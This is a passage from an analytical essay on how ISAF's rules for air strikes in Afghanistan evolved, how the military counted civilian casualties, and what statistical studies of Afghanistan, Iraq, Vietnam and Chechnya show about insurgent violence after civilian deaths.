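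Petraeus's remark also makes the two explanations harder to separate. A counterinsurgency campaign needs the host government's cooperation to succeed, so a general who tightens his rules because Karzai is furious is both giving in to pressure and correctly judging what his campaign needs. Perkins also combines the two explanations. He credits years of public pressure with building the case for change, but he calls NATO's internal recognition of the political damage the main driver.

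### What the dates can settle

The dates rule out some possible causes of the changes. The publication of *Troops in Contact* cannot have prompted McKiernan's September 2008 directive, because it came out later that month, although Human Rights Watch had been questioning ISAF before then. McChrystal's assessment cannot be the source of a directive he had signed eight weeks earlier. Azizabad, which happened later, cannot explain why McNeill was writing about Afghans' trust in June 2007.

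The evidence that one event caused another is much weaker. Perkins sees "clear cause and effect" between strikes and policy changes, but he chose three orders and described the strike that came before each. A fair test would include strikes that brought protest but no new order. In July 2008 an air strike in Nangarhar province killed 47 members of a wedding party. US spokesmen denied it, and Karzai ordered an investigation and visited the village, but no ISAF directive is known to have followed before the Azizabad strike seven weeks later. In April 2013 bombs killed at least 13 civilians in the village of Suno in Kunar province, and the UN criticised the attack, but Perkins reports no new order afterwards. Other orders had no mass-casualty strike to explain them, such as McChrystal's limits on night raids, which he based on what Afghans kept telling him.

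The timing of the 2009 change also makes its cause hard to identify. ISAF changed commanders six weeks after Granai, so the outcry could have forced the stricter rule in July, or McChrystal could have arrived intending to write it. By 23 June, eight days after he took command, his headquarters was already telling reporters what the order would require. That speed suggests that he came with the idea or that Central Command had already prepared for the change. ISAF has never published the drafts, which might show who proposed what and when.

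The handover to Petraeus in 2010 is a clearer test, because the strongest new complaints came from troops who found the rules too strict. Petraeus promised the Senate that he would "look very hard" at the issue but also called the rules "fundamentally sound", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Reports differed on what he then did. The Christian Science Monitor's *Afghanistan war* described the new directive as relaxing the rules slightly. The Irish Times' *Petraeus clarifies rules on air strikes* cited US officials who said that he had clarified the rules without rewriting them. Ceasefire.ca's *Petraeus tightens rules of engagement* repeated a Time report that he had expanded the ban on air strikes. Perkins says that Petraeus loosened the rules. He also says that the directive did not explicitly deal with bombing, although its published text covers every kind of "fires".

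The central limit survived on any of these readings, so McChrystal's personal convictions can't have been the only thing holding it in place. It also didn't give way as soon as pressure came from the other side. The handover doesn't show whether Petraeus kept the limit because he believed in it or because Karzai was still watching, and he had good reason both to believe in it and to take Karzai's scrutiny into account.

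### Who wrote the rules

The content of the orders is stronger evidence than their timing that practitioners drove the changes. In September 2008 Human Rights Watch recommended that forces not bomb densely populated areas unless their intelligence was highly reliable and someone had visually identified the target. That rule depends on what the attacker knows, whereas McKiernan's and McChrystal's rules depended on whether the troops had any other way to stay alive, which reads as if it was written by someone who had pictured a patrol in trouble. The idea of withdrawing, which McChrystal put into his directive, had also arisen inside the force. US planners told Human Rights Watch that after the 2007 review, troops were to consider other options before an air strike, including withdrawal where possible. Petraeus's requirement to establish that no civilians were present is closer to Human Rights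 Watch's proposal, but McNeill had already asked for a similar check in 2007.

In some cases the two groups worked on the rules together. After arriving in Kabul with McChrystal in 2009, Kolenda met Rachel Reid of Human Rights Watch, Erica Gaston of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, and others from the UN and aid groups. He writes that he, McChrystal's chief lawyer and others drew up recommendations for reform with them. Reid co-wrote the study in which he says this, so both had an interest in describing the cooperation as fruitful. But if Kolenda had wanted the credit for the military alone, he would have left her out. The meetings probably had more influence on later reforms than on the July directive, which McChrystal signed within about two weeks of taking command. Civilians had a part in the 2006 manual too, as Sewall, who ran a human rights centre at Harvard, had helped revise the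 doctrine.

This combined account, in which outsiders forced the subject onto the agenda and officers turned it into orders that a patrol could follow, fits the record better than crediting either group alone. It fits the events of June 2012 best. Karzai's office announced that NATO would never again bomb people's homes and villages. A military spokesman said that NATO would still attack insurgents in residential areas, but would not use bombs "while other means are available" if there was concern that civilians were present. The order required little change from ISAF. By NATO's count, only 19 of its 3,531 air strikes in the first half of that year had hit civilian buildings.

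Karzai made the next rule himself in February 2013, when he banned Afghan forces from requesting air strikes in residential areas "under any circumstances". The ban had no exception for self-defence, so an Afghan patrol trapped in a village could not request a strike, while an ISAF patrol in the same position could have done so under Allen's order. General Joseph Dunford, who had just taken over ISAF, said there were other ways to support the Afghans besides aviation.

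## How the military counted civilian casualties and learned from them

ISAF had no team dedicated to tracking civilian casualties until late 2008, when General McKiernan set up a cell at headquarters to record and analyse reports of them. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010), which Sewall and Lewis wrote for the Pentagon, gives the fullest account of the cell and is critical of it.

### From the first report to the spreadsheet

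Under the procedure in force from July 2009, a unit that thought it might have harmed civilians had two hours to send headquarters a first report with a rough number of casualties. Within another eight hours it had to send a second, describing the operation, any medical care it had given, and the local officials it had spoken to. If a civilian had died, or a soldier might have broken the rules, the unit had to send a third report after 72 hours to help ISAF decide whether to investigate. By mid-2010 ISAF had run only one investigation of its own, into the Kunduz tanker strike, and had left the others to the countries whose troops were involved.

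The tracking cell gathered these reports, looked for further incidents in ISAF's operations log, and entered everything in one database, an Excel spreadsheet. The cell was also supposed to check the entries, but it had only a handful of staff, with little background in analysis. They usually didn't see the national legal investigations, which were the most thorough accounts of the incidents. Investigators finished the Kunduz inquiry in early 2010, yet in June the spreadsheet still listed the civilian toll as unconfirmed. One special operations task force did not answer to ISAF and sent the cell no reports.

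Sewall and Lewis found many errors in the cell's entries for April 2010 alone. The cell had listed five dead Afghan soldiers as civilians and classified an air attack as mortar and artillery fire. For another incident, it recorded 15 wounded civilians, while the unit had reported three, plus 15 to 20 people with minor injuries. The cell's definition of a civilian also excluded government employees killed at work, so it would not have counted a teacher killed in her classroom.

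The reporting form caused a more serious problem. Its boxes for civilian dead and wounded started at zero and stayed there until someone had assessed the scene, so a reader at headquarters couldn't tell a strike that had hurt no civilians from one that nobody had checked. Unchecked strikes were common. One battalion's operations officer estimated that his unit managed a damage assessment after only 10 to 15 percent of its air strikes and artillery or mortar fire, because of the terrain and insurgent control of some of the ground. The Taliban had also learned to ambush troops who came back to look. Some units relied on villagers to bring their casualties to the base gate, which missed anyone who lived too far away or feared Taliban reprisals.

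Follow-up on civilian casualties varied from case to case. Amnesty International (2016) describes a bombing in Laghman province after which villagers complained to the district and provincial governors, but no investigator contacted the victims' relatives. An article in War on the Rocks describes how a US soldier shot and killed a man named Mohamed because the company commander thought that he and his son were planting a bomb. The American commander ordered a formal investigation, although no reporter, aid group or member of Congress had asked about the death. These two cases don't show how often either response occurred, but Mohamed's shows that the military could open an investigation without outside pressure.

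### From the spreadsheet to a change in practice

The cell mostly produced totals by date and type of incident, which other headquarters staff passed on to the ISAF commander. In February 2010 General McChrystal was still asking whether particular units caused more incidents than others, and whether the risk changed with how long a unit had been in Afghanistan. His staff couldn't tell him. The spreadsheet recorded one Marine task force under six names, so even a count by unit took days of work.

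Regional Command South, a lower headquarters that ran the war around Kandahar and Helmand, did better. It had its own casualty manager, who looked each month for trends and for places where incidents clustered. When a unit's rate was unusually high, he raised it with the unit's commanders. In several cases the headquarters sent its best available expert to coach a unit's soldiers and find out why they were having so many escalation-of-force incidents, in which troops use graded warnings and shots against people who may be a threat. The data changed what the headquarters did, but Sewall and Lewis don't give the units' later rates, so we don't know whether fewer people died.

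Most lessons did not spread widely. Air Force researchers talked to fifty airmen. Virtually all knew about the Granai strike of May 2009, but only four had heard of any other air strike that had harmed civilians. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs had personally pushed for the Granai lessons to reach deploying troops, but the ground commander, the air controllers and the bomber pilot involved in the strike told the study team they did not know of any of those lessons.

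In 2011 ISAF replaced the cell with a Civilian Casualty Mitigation Team and assigned it to study the causes of civilian casualties and recommend changes, as well as keep count. This was close to what Sewall and Lewis had asked for the year before.

### What the 2010 study found

The study began in conversations with Petraeus and McChrystal, who gave the team unusual access. A core team of four spent a week in Afghanistan in February 2010 and several more weeks in the region that April. They interviewed troops, commanders, Afghan ministers and aid organisations, and reviewed the ISAF database, unit reports and legal investigations. US Special Operations Command paid for part of the work. The team had no time for a systematic poll of soldiers and never watched units train. It was also assessing the policies of the generals who had backed the study, but it criticised ISAF freely, so their backing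 probably did little to bias the findings.

Between 2007 and mid-2009, air strikes, mostly in support of troops on the ground, caused 60 percent of the civilian deaths for which US forces were responsible. Strikes that harmed civilians killed an average of ten civilians each when they hit a compound or its surroundings, and one when they hit something else. Special operations forces, including the air strikes they called in, accounted for about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces in the same period.

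Many of the incidents involved mistaken identification. Afghan farmers often dig at night, when it is cooler, and from a distance a man with a shovel can look like a man burying a bomb. Troops made this worse by using terms over the radio like "military-age male", which suggested a fighter, and anyone digging could be described as a bomb-layer in the next message. In several incidents involving drones, someone watching the video or handling the information knew a fact that might have stopped the strike, but it never reached the person making the decision.

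Communication also failed in Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010, when US helicopters fired on three vehicles carrying civilians. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reported up to 23 dead and 12 injured, and blamed shortcomings in training, communication and decision-making. A drone crew in the United States was involved. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), defence analysts had long complained that such crews had little experience on the ground in Afghanistan and could not always interpret what their cameras showed.

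By the first half of 2010, escalation of force had overtaken air strikes as the largest cause of civilian casualties from ISAF operations. Sewall and Lewis examined 43 such incidents from January to May and found only four in which the Afghans involved had shown clear hostile intent at the outset, for example by throwing rocks. In the rest, soldiers were trying to find out whether someone was a threat, and the person didn't understand what they wanted. Signals varied between units, so a driver who knew the routine in his own village could misread it in the next. Canadian troops asked some local Afghans about a new laser for warning drivers to stop, and learned that its green beam was confusing because green means go.

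This part of the study best shows what counting could do. The team plotted how far away people were when troops fired, and found that most civilian deaths in these encounters happened at 20 to 100 metres. A sergeant at one checkpoint could not have seen this pattern, because he might witness one such shooting in a whole tour. Meanwhile, the Marine Corps was sending its units plastic shields and shin guards, which help against a crowd throwing stones but not against a car approaching from 80 metres.

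To close these gaps, the study recommended that the Pentagon give one office responsibility for civilian casualties, which no one there had, and train a group of specialists. It advised ISAF to set the casualty boxes to "unknown" until someone had checked, compare notes informally with the UN, the Red Cross and the Afghan human rights commission, and investigate incidents jointly with the Afghan government. It also recommended that units report near misses, in which they had rightly held fire. For fact-finding, it proposed an inquiry modelled on air safety investigations and separate from legal proceedings, because many soldiers feared that what they told a legal investigator could be used against them.

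### Why the camera misses the dead

Where troops couldn't visit the scene, ISAF often relied on video from aircraft. According to a finding usually credited to Lewis, aerial video had missed the civilian casualties in 19 of 21 incidents in 2010 in which investigators on the ground confirmed them. The released chapters of the 2010 study don't contain this figure. The study was finished in July of that year, so a count covering all of 2010 must come from later work, possibly *Enduring Lessons*, Lewis's follow-up for the US Department of Defense.

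The figure shows that seeing no civilian casualties from the air is weak evidence that there were none. It doesn't mean that video is wrong nine times out of ten, because the sample leaves out every strike that the video correctly showed to have harmed no civilians. In all 21 incidents, civilians had been hurt and someone had gone to look.

Analysts can miss civilian casualties in overhead video, mostly for physical reasons. The video doesn't show people under a collapsed roof, and a dead farmer looks the same as a dead insurgent who dressed the same way. Afghan custom requires a quick burial, so the bodies may be gone before anyone looks again. US doctrine also defined a battle damage assessment as a check on a strike's effect on the enemy, so the people watching the video were not necessarily looking for civilians.

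Two weeks after the battle at Granai, the Associated Press (2009) reported that a US spokesman had put the civilian dead at no more than 30, based on video from the jets and the ground commander's account. The video showed insurgents streaming into homes that aircraft later bombed, but not who was already inside. The spokesman's best evidence on that point was that troops had seen about 300 villagers flee before the fighting. At Azizabad, the video that led to the recount came from a mobile phone on the ground, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. acknowledges higher Afghan civilian toll in strike*.

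### What the counts show for 2008 to 2012

The UN mission in Kabul kept a separate count. The figures below are the ones it first published in its annual reports, and they combine deaths it attributed to international forces and to Afghan government forces. The Pentagon blacked out the ISAF totals in the 2010 study, so the public version shows only whether they rose or fell.

| Year | Civilian deaths, UN count | Of these, from air strikes | ISAF's own data |
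|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 828 | 552 | Tracking cell founded late in the year |
| 2009 | 596 | 359 | Casualties roughly level |
| 2010 | 440 | 171 | Roughly level to June |
| 2011 | 410 | 187 | Overall fall, 2010 to 2013 |
| 2012 | 316 | 126 | Overall fall, 2010 to 2013 |

The last two entries for ISAF come from *Recounting the Dead*, an analysis of the civilian casualties that ISAF caused from 2010 to 2013. The two counts differ for the period around McChrystal's directive, when the UN recorded a clear fall and ISAF recorded almost none. This may be partly because ISAF's figures include the wounded, while the UN column shows only deaths and also includes people killed by Afghan forces.

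CNA, the research organisation that employed Lewis, has claimed that civilian casualties fell by 20 percent in the first year of the 2009 directive. The UN's figures, which fell by 26 percent from 2009 to 2010, make that plausible. But the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* states that casualties stayed roughly constant over 2009 and the first half of 2010, which is harder to reconcile with CNA's claim unless CNA adjusted for the growing size of the force or compared different months.

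Adjusting for the size of the force matters because if a force grows by half and the number of people it harms stays the same, the rate per soldier falls by a third. The study found that harm declined relative to both the number of soldiers and the amount of fighting. But the adjustment assumes that more soldiers would otherwise have led to more civilian deaths. A larger force might instead need fewer air strikes, since a patrol in trouble can call on another patrol. In that case, the reinforcements caused some of the decline that the adjustment attributes to the directive.

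### Whether the directives caused the fall

The evidence that the directive reduced civilian casualties is strongest for air strikes. Sewall and Lewis compared the first six months of 2009 with the same months of 2010 to allow for the lull in fighting each winter. Civilian casualties from air strikes fell by about half, and those from fixed-wing aircraft fell by 73 percent, even though there were more troops and more fighting. Some of that drop would have happened regardless of the directive, because the earlier period includes the deaths at Granai. The number of incidents also fell by roughly half, and it is a better measure because it counts Granai only once.

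The targets of the US air attacks that harmed civilians also changed. Before mid-2009 most of these attacks hit compounds or the ground next to them, and afterwards most hit people or vehicles. McChrystal's order restricted strikes on compounds. It did not address checkpoints or ordinary rifle fire in the same detail, and casualties from both went up. If the war had simply become less dangerous for civilians overall, we would expect those casualties to have fallen too.

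Other changes happened at the same time, though. American special operations forces had their own tactical directive from January 2009, six months before McChrystal's. One of their two main elements then reworked its methods after criticism from the press and the Afghan government, and commanders moved the other away from raids and towards training Afghans. Since these forces had been responsible for about half of the US-caused casualties, their reforms alone could have lowered the totals. The UN's count of deaths from air strikes also fell by a third between 2008 and 2009, and McKiernan's rules were in force for nearly half of 2009.

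Some of the harm may have shifted from jets to helicopters, since troops who could no longer get a jet to bomb a compound might have asked for a helicopter instead. The study raises this possibility but could not test it, because Army helicopter crews reported their attacks on PowerPoint slides that nobody stored centrally. The study also contradicts itself, reporting in one chapter that civilian casualties caused by helicopters fell by 30 percent and in another that they rose. Officers in the south also believed that a separate order against warning shots had increased deaths at checkpoints by removing a step between a signal and a lethal shot.

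*Recounting the Dead* likewise found that the later decline depended on whether ISAF was using air power or ground operations. On this evidence, the 2009 directive probably reduced deaths from air strikes on homes, perhaps by a lot, but no one has separated its effect from that of the accompanying reforms. Type Investigations read the 2010 study less generously and concluded that the directives had been "less than ideally effective".

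The fall in civilian casualties is harder to attribute to the tracking cell. Karlshoej-Pedersen, Lewis and Dorsey (2025), in *Civilian harm mitigation in large-scale combat operations*, write that US forces tracked and investigated allegations, found the root causes and refined their training and procedures, and that this reduced casualties with no apparent harm to the mission. Lewis helped to lead that work. The steepest measured fall, in casualties from fixed-wing aircraft, came between mid-2009 and mid-2010, when the cell still couldn't identify which units were harming civilians. During those months, aircrews filed a standard report after every mission, and their squadrons met each week to review every strike, good and bad. Sewall and Lewis thought these reports and reviews probably explained part of the drop.

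## Statistical studies of insurgent violence after civilian deaths

McChrystal justified his 2009 directive by predicting that alienated Afghans would put his troops in more danger than restraint would. To test that prediction, we need to know whether insurgents attack more in a place after foreign troops kill civilians there than they otherwise would have. The later fall in deaths from air strikes doesn't tell us this. Shapiro (2014), in *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*, observed that arguments about drone strikes often depend on untested claims about how people react to civilian deaths. Shapiro, a Princeton political scientist who once served in the US Navy's special forces, worked on two of the main attempts to test such claims, in Afghanistan and Iraq.

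### Why attacks might rise or fall

The simplest reason to expect more attacks is revenge. A man whose brother has died joins the insurgents or starts helping them. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) cites research on the Pashtun social code, under which a man who fails to avenge a dishonour can become an outcast. Revenge should raise attacks gradually, and mostly near the place of the death, because the relatives live there. Recruitment also works through anger, but among people who heard about the death without knowing the victim, so it should raise attacks in other districts as well.

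Civilian deaths can also reduce the information that troops receive. Insurgents who bury a bomb beside a road can rarely hide it from everyone in the village. Villagers who are angry with the troops or afraid of them may keep quiet, and the bomb goes off. This effect should appear within days or weeks rather than months, and villagers should tell the troops more after insurgents kill civilians. Shaver and Shapiro (2016), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, found that tips to coalition forces in Iraq fell after government forces killed civilians.

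Other effects would reduce attacks. Troops accept more risk to civilians when the target is valuable, so a strike that kills a family may also kill a skilled bomb-maker. Condra and colleagues call this the capacity effect and expect it to last only until the insurgents replace him. They don't consider deterrence, in which villagers turn insurgents away for fear of another strike.

These effects can all occur at once, and a count of attacks measures only their net effect. If revenge adds two attacks in a month and the dead bomb-maker would have carried out two, the count doesn't change.

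### The 2010 study of Afghanistan

Condra and colleagues used ISAF's records of civilians killed or wounded between January 2009 and March 2010. These covered 4,077 people in 2,118 incidents, and insurgents had caused most of the harm. The researchers counted civilian casualties and violent incidents between ISAF and insurgents for each district in each two-week period.

The casualty records came from ISAF's tracking cell, whose reporting form showed zero until someone had checked, so some districts that the researchers counted as having no casualties probably had some. Random errors of this kind normally make an effect look smaller than it is, but these weren't entirely random, because troops had the most trouble checking in areas that insurgents controlled. The findings are therefore most informative about places that ISAF could reach.

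The main difficulty is that districts with heavy fighting will have both more civilian casualties and more attacks, even if neither causes the other. Condra and colleagues therefore compared districts only with others that had a similar recent history of violence. For each district and period, they took the current number of attacks per 1,000 residents, the average over the previous three periods, and seven earlier values of that average. They sorted each number into one of a few bands, from very low to very high, and grouped two districts only if their bands matched for all nine numbers. They reasoned that, within a group, it was largely chance whether troops hurt a bystander in a particular fortnight, so they could attribute a later difference in attacks to the casualties.

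Each civilian casualty that ISAF caused predicted about 0.03 more attacks per 1,000 residents over the following six weeks. The effect peaked 16 weeks after the incident. Casualties that insurgents caused had no significant effect. Before ISAF caused casualties in a district, that district had seen no more attacks than the others in its group, which supports the method.

The researchers ran separate regressions to find the mechanism. Civilian casualties changed the trend in attacks but not the short-term fluctuations around it, which is evidence against the information and capacity effects. Casualties in neighbouring districts had a much smaller effect than those in the district itself, which is evidence against recruitment and leaves revenge as the best fit.

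However, the matching can't account for operations ISAF was about to begin. If a battalion were moving into a district to clear it, its first patrols might hurt some civilians, and the fighting might then grow for months whether or not anyone wanted revenge. In the data, this would look just like revenge building slowly. The matching variables also leave out the time of year, although fighting in Afghanistan picks up in spring and dies down in winter. Matching on earlier increases in violence captures only part of this seasonal pattern.

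To address the first problem, Condra and colleagues preferred to look at homemade bombs, because insurgents decide when to plant them, while a firefight may start because ISAF went looking for one. Civilian casualties predicted more of these bombs too. This only partly solves the problem, because a battalion that sends out more patrols will also run into more bombs.

### What the estimate means for one district

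An average Afghan district in the study had 83,000 residents, and an average incident caused by ISAF killed or wounded two civilians. Suppose that soldiers at a checkpoint in such a district fire on a car and wound the two people inside. The predicted number of extra attacks over the next six weeks is the effect per 1,000 residents, times 83, times two casualties:

0.03 × 83 × 2 ≈ 5

Condra and colleagues report six additional violent incidents, which matches the published effect if it was just under 0.035 before rounding. Six would be a very large response to one incident at a checkpoint.

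Shapiro gave a much smaller number when he presented the study in Washington on 3 August 2010. According to RFE/RL, he said that avoiding two such incidents would mean one fewer attack in an average district over six weeks. That is half an attack per incident, about a twelfth of the paper's figure. The most likely explanation is an error in the units. If the effect was 0.03 attacks per 10,000 residents instead of per 1,000, the calculation becomes 0.03 × 8.3 × 2, or almost exactly half an attack. The paper's regression on homemade bombs also suggests a small effect, since an incident with ten casualties predicts only about one more bomb attack in the following two months.

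The estimate is statistically significant, so chance alone is unlikely to have produced it, but estimates of the effect's size differ by far more than ordinary sampling error would explain. I would trust the direction of the effect and treat half an attack as plausible, but I would not rely on the estimate of six attacks.

A company commander in a district with regular fighting could not have noticed an effect of half an attack over six weeks, particularly if it was still growing when his unit went home. Kolenda reached the same conclusion in his valley because elders told him why people were fighting. Condra and colleagues needed records from the whole country to detect the effect. They published a year after McChrystal signed his directive, so the generals can't have got the idea from them.

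It is also unclear how far the estimate applies to the strikes that McChrystal restricted. When air strikes on compounds harmed civilians, they had killed ten on average, not two. Multiplying the effect by five assumes that the tenth death in a family provokes as much violence as the first, and that Afghans react to a bombed house as they do to a shooting at a checkpoint.

Shapiro argued that avoiding civilian casualties saves American lives. For Helmand, he estimated that avoiding ten average incidents would prevent six attacks and one American casualty. That estimate doesn't include casualties that result from restraint. To avoid those ten incidents, commanders would have to withhold or delay force many more times, because they can't know beforehand which strikes will hurt civilians. If this led to more than one American casualty, the troops would be worse off over that period. Condra and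 colleagues acknowledge that restraint carries a greater risk, but they don't estimate how much.

### Why Iraq looked different

Condra and colleagues repeated the analysis for Iraq, using data from February 2004 to December 2008, and found no effect on the trend in attacks. Their data on civilian deaths came from Iraq Body Count, a non-profit organisation that compiles reports from the press, hospitals and morgues. Their data on attacks came from US military records, which listed 168,730 attacks on coalition and Iraqi government forces.

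Condra and Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame*, did find an effect in Iraq over shorter periods. Insurgent attacks rose after the coalition killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed them, though the fall did not appear in Sunni areas, where the insurgency had most support. In an earlier version of their work, which the 2010 paper summarises, each civilian death that the coalition caused predicted 0.038 more attacks per 100,000 residents across the country in the following week. In an average Sunni district of about 146,000 people, a typical incident with two deaths predicted 0.63 more attacks that week. This is much closer to Shapiro's figure of half an attack for Afghanistan than to six.

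Their comparison also relies on chance. Given a district's recent level of violence, whether a stray shell lands in a market or in the field beside it is largely accidental and has little to do with what insurgents had planned for the following week. In their online supporting evidence, Condra and Shapiro report that the main results hold when they exclude Baghdad and account for existing trends in attacks.

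Condra and colleagues attribute the difference between the countries to what the insurgents lacked. In Iraq, they argue, insurgents had enough fighters but needed their neighbours to keep quiet, so a civilian death helped them immediately but only briefly. In Afghanistan they needed fighters, and a civilian death slowly brought some in. This is plausible, since Iraqi insurgents fought mainly in cities, in competing groups, while the Afghan insurgency was mostly rural and more centralised. But the researchers offered this explanation after seeing the results, and two countries are too few to test it.

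The records might also explain some of the difference. The Afghanistan data covered 15 months and included both dead and wounded civilians, as reported by soldiers. The Iraq data covered almost five years and included only deaths, mostly as reported by journalists. A slow effect in one phase of the Iraq war could disappear in an average over the whole period.

### Bombing in Vietnam

The studies of Afghanistan and Iraq combine checkpoint shootings, artillery and air strikes, while research on the Vietnam War isolates bombing. In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) asked whether bombing changed who controlled a hamlet, the smallest unit of settlement in the records. They used the US military's Hamlet Evaluation System, which rated hamlets on a five-point scale (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2011). Officials repeated the ratings, so the researchers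 could follow each hamlet before and after the bombing.

American aircraft were more likely to bomb hamlets where the communist insurgents, the Viet Cong, were already strong, so simply comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets would make the bombing appear to cause control that the Viet Cong already had. Kocher and colleagues used several methods to address this. One used a computer search to pair each bombed hamlet with the most similar unbombed ones. Another used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether a hamlet gets bombed but has no other connection with who controls it later. Every method showed that bombing civilians shifted control towards the Viet Cong, according to the abstract, which Blattman reprinted in his blog post *In case you needed further convincing…*. Cornell's press release, which Newswise carried under the headline *Aerial bombing can swell the ranks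 of insurgents*, adds that bombing drove neutral civilians to the enemy's side.

Dell and Querubin (2018) could better separate cause from effect because the way the US military had chosen its targets was close to an experiment. An algorithm turned information about each hamlet into a security score and rounded it to a grade, which planners used to direct air strikes. Two hamlets with scores of 2.49 and 2.51, for example, would be almost equally secure, but rounding would put them in different grades, and the one with the worse grade would be likely to get more bombs. Comparing many such pairs shows what the extra bombing did, since the hamlets should otherwise differ little.

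The extra bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity, weakened local government, and reduced civic life outside the communist movement. This is the most convincing result in the literature because it doesn't depend on the researchers having thought of every way in which bombed and unbombed hamlets might differ. Strictly, it applies only to hamlets whose scores were near a rounding line. A Viet Cong stronghold with the worst possible score might have responded differently.

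Their result also suggests a danger in the targeting procedure. A poor score made a hamlet more likely to be bombed, and the bombing strengthened the insurgents, which could lower the score and lead to more bombing. An officer who looked only at the scores might have concluded each time that the hamlet needed more bombing.

Dell and Querubin also compared places on either side of a boundary between two military regions, one commanded by the US Marines and the other by the US Army. The Marines emphasised winning local support, with troops living in villages and working on development projects, while the Army relied on overwhelming firepower. The Army's approach "plausibly increased insurgent attacks" and worsened people's attitudes towards the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. The cautious wording is justified because the Marines differed from the Army in much more than how many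 bombs they used, so we can't use this comparison to estimate how much a limit on bombing would achieve by itself.

### Air strikes that killed nobody

Pepinsky told The Cornell Daily Sun that he hoped the Vietnam study would encourage the US military to release its data on bombing in Afghanistan and Iraq. The political scientist Jason Lyall later analysed nearly 23,000 US Air Force operations in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2011. He used satellite imagery to locate the strikes, and compared bombed villages with villages that had not been bombed. According to *The Psychology of Aerial Bombardment*, a summary of his work, Taliban attacks rose significantly in the bombed villages and stayed higher for at least 120 days.

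So far this agrees with Condra and colleagues. But Lyall found that the Taliban responded just as strongly to a "show of force" as to a strike that killed civilians. In a show of force, an aircraft appears over a village to frighten insurgents but drops nothing, so there are no deaths to avenge. Lyall argues that insurgents are protecting their reputation. Everyone in the village has seen the aircraft, so the Taliban hit back to show that they aren't afraid.

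If he is right, the generals' policy was sound, but their reasons for it were partly mistaken. Fewer air operations would reduce insurgent attacks, but making each strike less deadly to civilians would not, and neither would replacing a bomb with a low pass over the village. McChrystal's directive should still have helped wherever it led a patrol to withdraw without calling in aircraft.

Villages that were bombed and villages that saw only a show of force may both have had more attacks afterwards simply because insurgents willing to fight were already nearby. Aircraft usually came because a patrol was in trouble, whether or not they then dropped bombs. Comparing these villages with others that had similar levels of violence reduces this problem but may not remove it. The Vietnam result doesn't have this weakness, so I would give it more weight on whether bombing causes attacks. It doesn't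 show whether civilian deaths were the reason, because Dell and Querubin measured the effect of bombing as a whole.

### Shelling in Chechnya

Lyall had already published the best-known result against the generals' view in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009). Russian artillery shelled villages in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005, often without a specific target. Lyall paired shelled villages with similar villages that were not shelled and compared how insurgent attacks changed in each. Attacks in the shelled villages fell by 24 percent relative to the others.

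The comparison is useful because the shelling was haphazard. If the gunners had aimed at villages where insurgent activity was growing, shelled and unshelled villages would already have been following different trends. The haphazard shelling also makes the fall in attacks surprising, because villagers had little reason to think that cooperating with the Russians would keep them safe. One explanation is deterrence, in which villagers pressed the insurgents to stay away. The shelling may also have reduced attacks without deterring anyone, by killing fighters, destroying supplies, or driving out the people who had been feeding the insurgents.

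A fall in attacks in one village might also mean that the insurgents had moved. If they left a shelled village and fought from an unshelled one nearby, the gap in attacks between the two would widen even if the total stayed the same.

The Chechen result shows that killing civilians does not always strengthen an insurgency. It is much weaker evidence that ISAF could have reduced attacks by shelling villages. Russia was prepared to flatten towns and had a local government that depended on it for survival, whereas ISAF needed the support of allied parliaments and of Karzai. Even if terror had worked in a particular Afghan village, ISAF could hardly have kept it up long enough to matter.

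### Beyond the village and the district

All of these studies compare some places with others, so they can't detect an effect that reaches every place at once. If news of the Granai strike gave the Taliban a few more recruits in every district, attacks would rise in both the bombed district and the comparison districts, and the difference between them would stay the same. Condra and colleagues may therefore have ruled out recruitment too quickly. Their test could detect local anger but not anger that spread by radio to the whole country, and this problem is worst for the strikes that mattered most politically.

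The studies also do not establish whether restraint could have changed the outcome of the war. Fewer attacks in a district might mean that the insurgents are losing, or that they control it and have nobody left to fight. The Vietnam studies partly avoid this problem by measuring control and political activity as well as violence, but they still measure these hamlet by hamlet. Comparing districts could not isolate the reasons the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, years after ISAF had tightened its rules.

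None of the data comes from after 2011 or from a war between two states' armies. Revenge, recruitment and information all matter because insurgents live among civilians and depend on them for fighters, shelter and silence. A state that conscripts its soldiers doesn't need bereaved relatives to volunteer, and villagers far behind its front line can rarely warn the other side about a bomb. Civilian deaths might still harden such an enemy's resolve or lose the attacker allies, but a commander who wanted to restrict bombing in such a war would need other evidence that restrictions would protect his own troops.

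## Surveys and tip-line records of how civilians responded

Counts of attacks show what insurgents did after troops killed civilians, but not what villagers thought. Researchers have tested that part of the generals' argument by surveying Afghans and counting the tips civilians gave to the security forces.

### Why direct questions fail

A farmer in Helmand has little reason to be honest when a stranger asks whether he supports the Taliban, because his answer might reach the Taliban or the foreigners who pay for the local clinic. The main survey on this question is reported in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Blair and Imai 2013). The figures below come from its working-paper version (Lyall, Imai and Blair 2011). An average of three people besides the interviewer were present at each session, and the survey firm had to negotiate access with elders, militia commanders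 and Taliban leaders. Interviewers in dangerous places may also invent answers, a practice Afghans call "curb-squatting". ISAF nevertheless relied on a regular survey with nearly 350 direct questions, including some about support for each side.

An endorsement experiment measures support for the Taliban or ISAF indirectly, by testing whether their endorsement changes how people rate a policy. Suppose interviewers ask 300 villagers to rate a plan for prison reform from 1 to 5. A random 100 hear only the plan, another 100 hear that the Taliban proposed it, and the rest hear that foreign forces did. If the average ratings are 3.5, 3.7 and 2.9, the Taliban's endorsement raised the average by 0.2 and the foreign forces' endorsement lowered it by 0.6. The three groups should otherwise feel much the same about prisons, so the differences reflect what people think of the endorser. A single villager's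 rating doesn't reveal his loyalties, because he may simply like or dislike the plan.

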